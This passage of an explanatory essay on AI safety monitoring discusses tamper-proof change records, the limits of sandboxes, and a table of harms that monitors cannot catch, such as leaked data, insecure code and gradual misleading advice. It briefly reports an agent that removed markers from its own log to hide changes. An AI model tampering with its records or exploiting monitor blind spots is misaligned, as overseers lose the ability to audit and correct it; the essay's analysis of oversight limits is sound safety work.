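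A record of a program's changes is more reliable if the program cannot alter that record. The agent that removed those markers controlled its own log but not the archive, so the archive still showed what it had changed. Zhang and colleagues also suggest giving future systems a part that the program cannot modify and that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

Researchers in 2026 still keep some parts out of the program's reach, such as the tests in Hyperagents and the labelled examples in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, but not all of them audit their evolved agents for safety.

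A sandbox restricts a program while it runs inside, but doesn't protect people who later use the program's output elsewhere. Code that lacks a standard security check, like some of the code that Roesner and Kohno's agents wrote, could run harmlessly in a sandbox and expose its users to an attack months later.

### What a monitor cannot catch

A monitor needs a limit it can measure, enough warning to act, and a safe state it can put the system into. Engineers can sometimes relax the first requirement. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor for test flights, where safety limits are hard to write down. Its designers calibrate it on simulated flights so that its alerts leave the pilot time to abort. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes monitoring the surroundings instead, and starting a low-risk manoeuvre when conditions such as the weather move outside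 the range the system is certified for. The thermometer on the tone detector would work the same way.

Some harms are still out of reach:

| Possible harm | Measurable limit | Warning in time | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone hits a wall | Distance and speed | Yes, at 12 metres or more | Hovering |
| Program runs without end | Running time | Yes | Stopped |
| Agent sends out private data | Partly, for data that people have labelled | Only before sending | None after sending |
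| Agent writes code with an unfamiliar kind of security flaw | None | Often only after an attack | None once data is stolen |
| Assistant gradually misleads many people | None that people agree on | Often none for months | None |

The harms in the last two rows, flawed code and misleading advice, meet none of the conditions. Each line of the code may look normal, and the damage happens on other people's computers, where stopping the agent has no effect. Any single answer may seem reasonable, and nobody can undo the decisions people have already based on it. Developers can restrict where such systems work and have people review their output before anyone relies on it, but reviewing only a sample has the same statistical limits as any other test.
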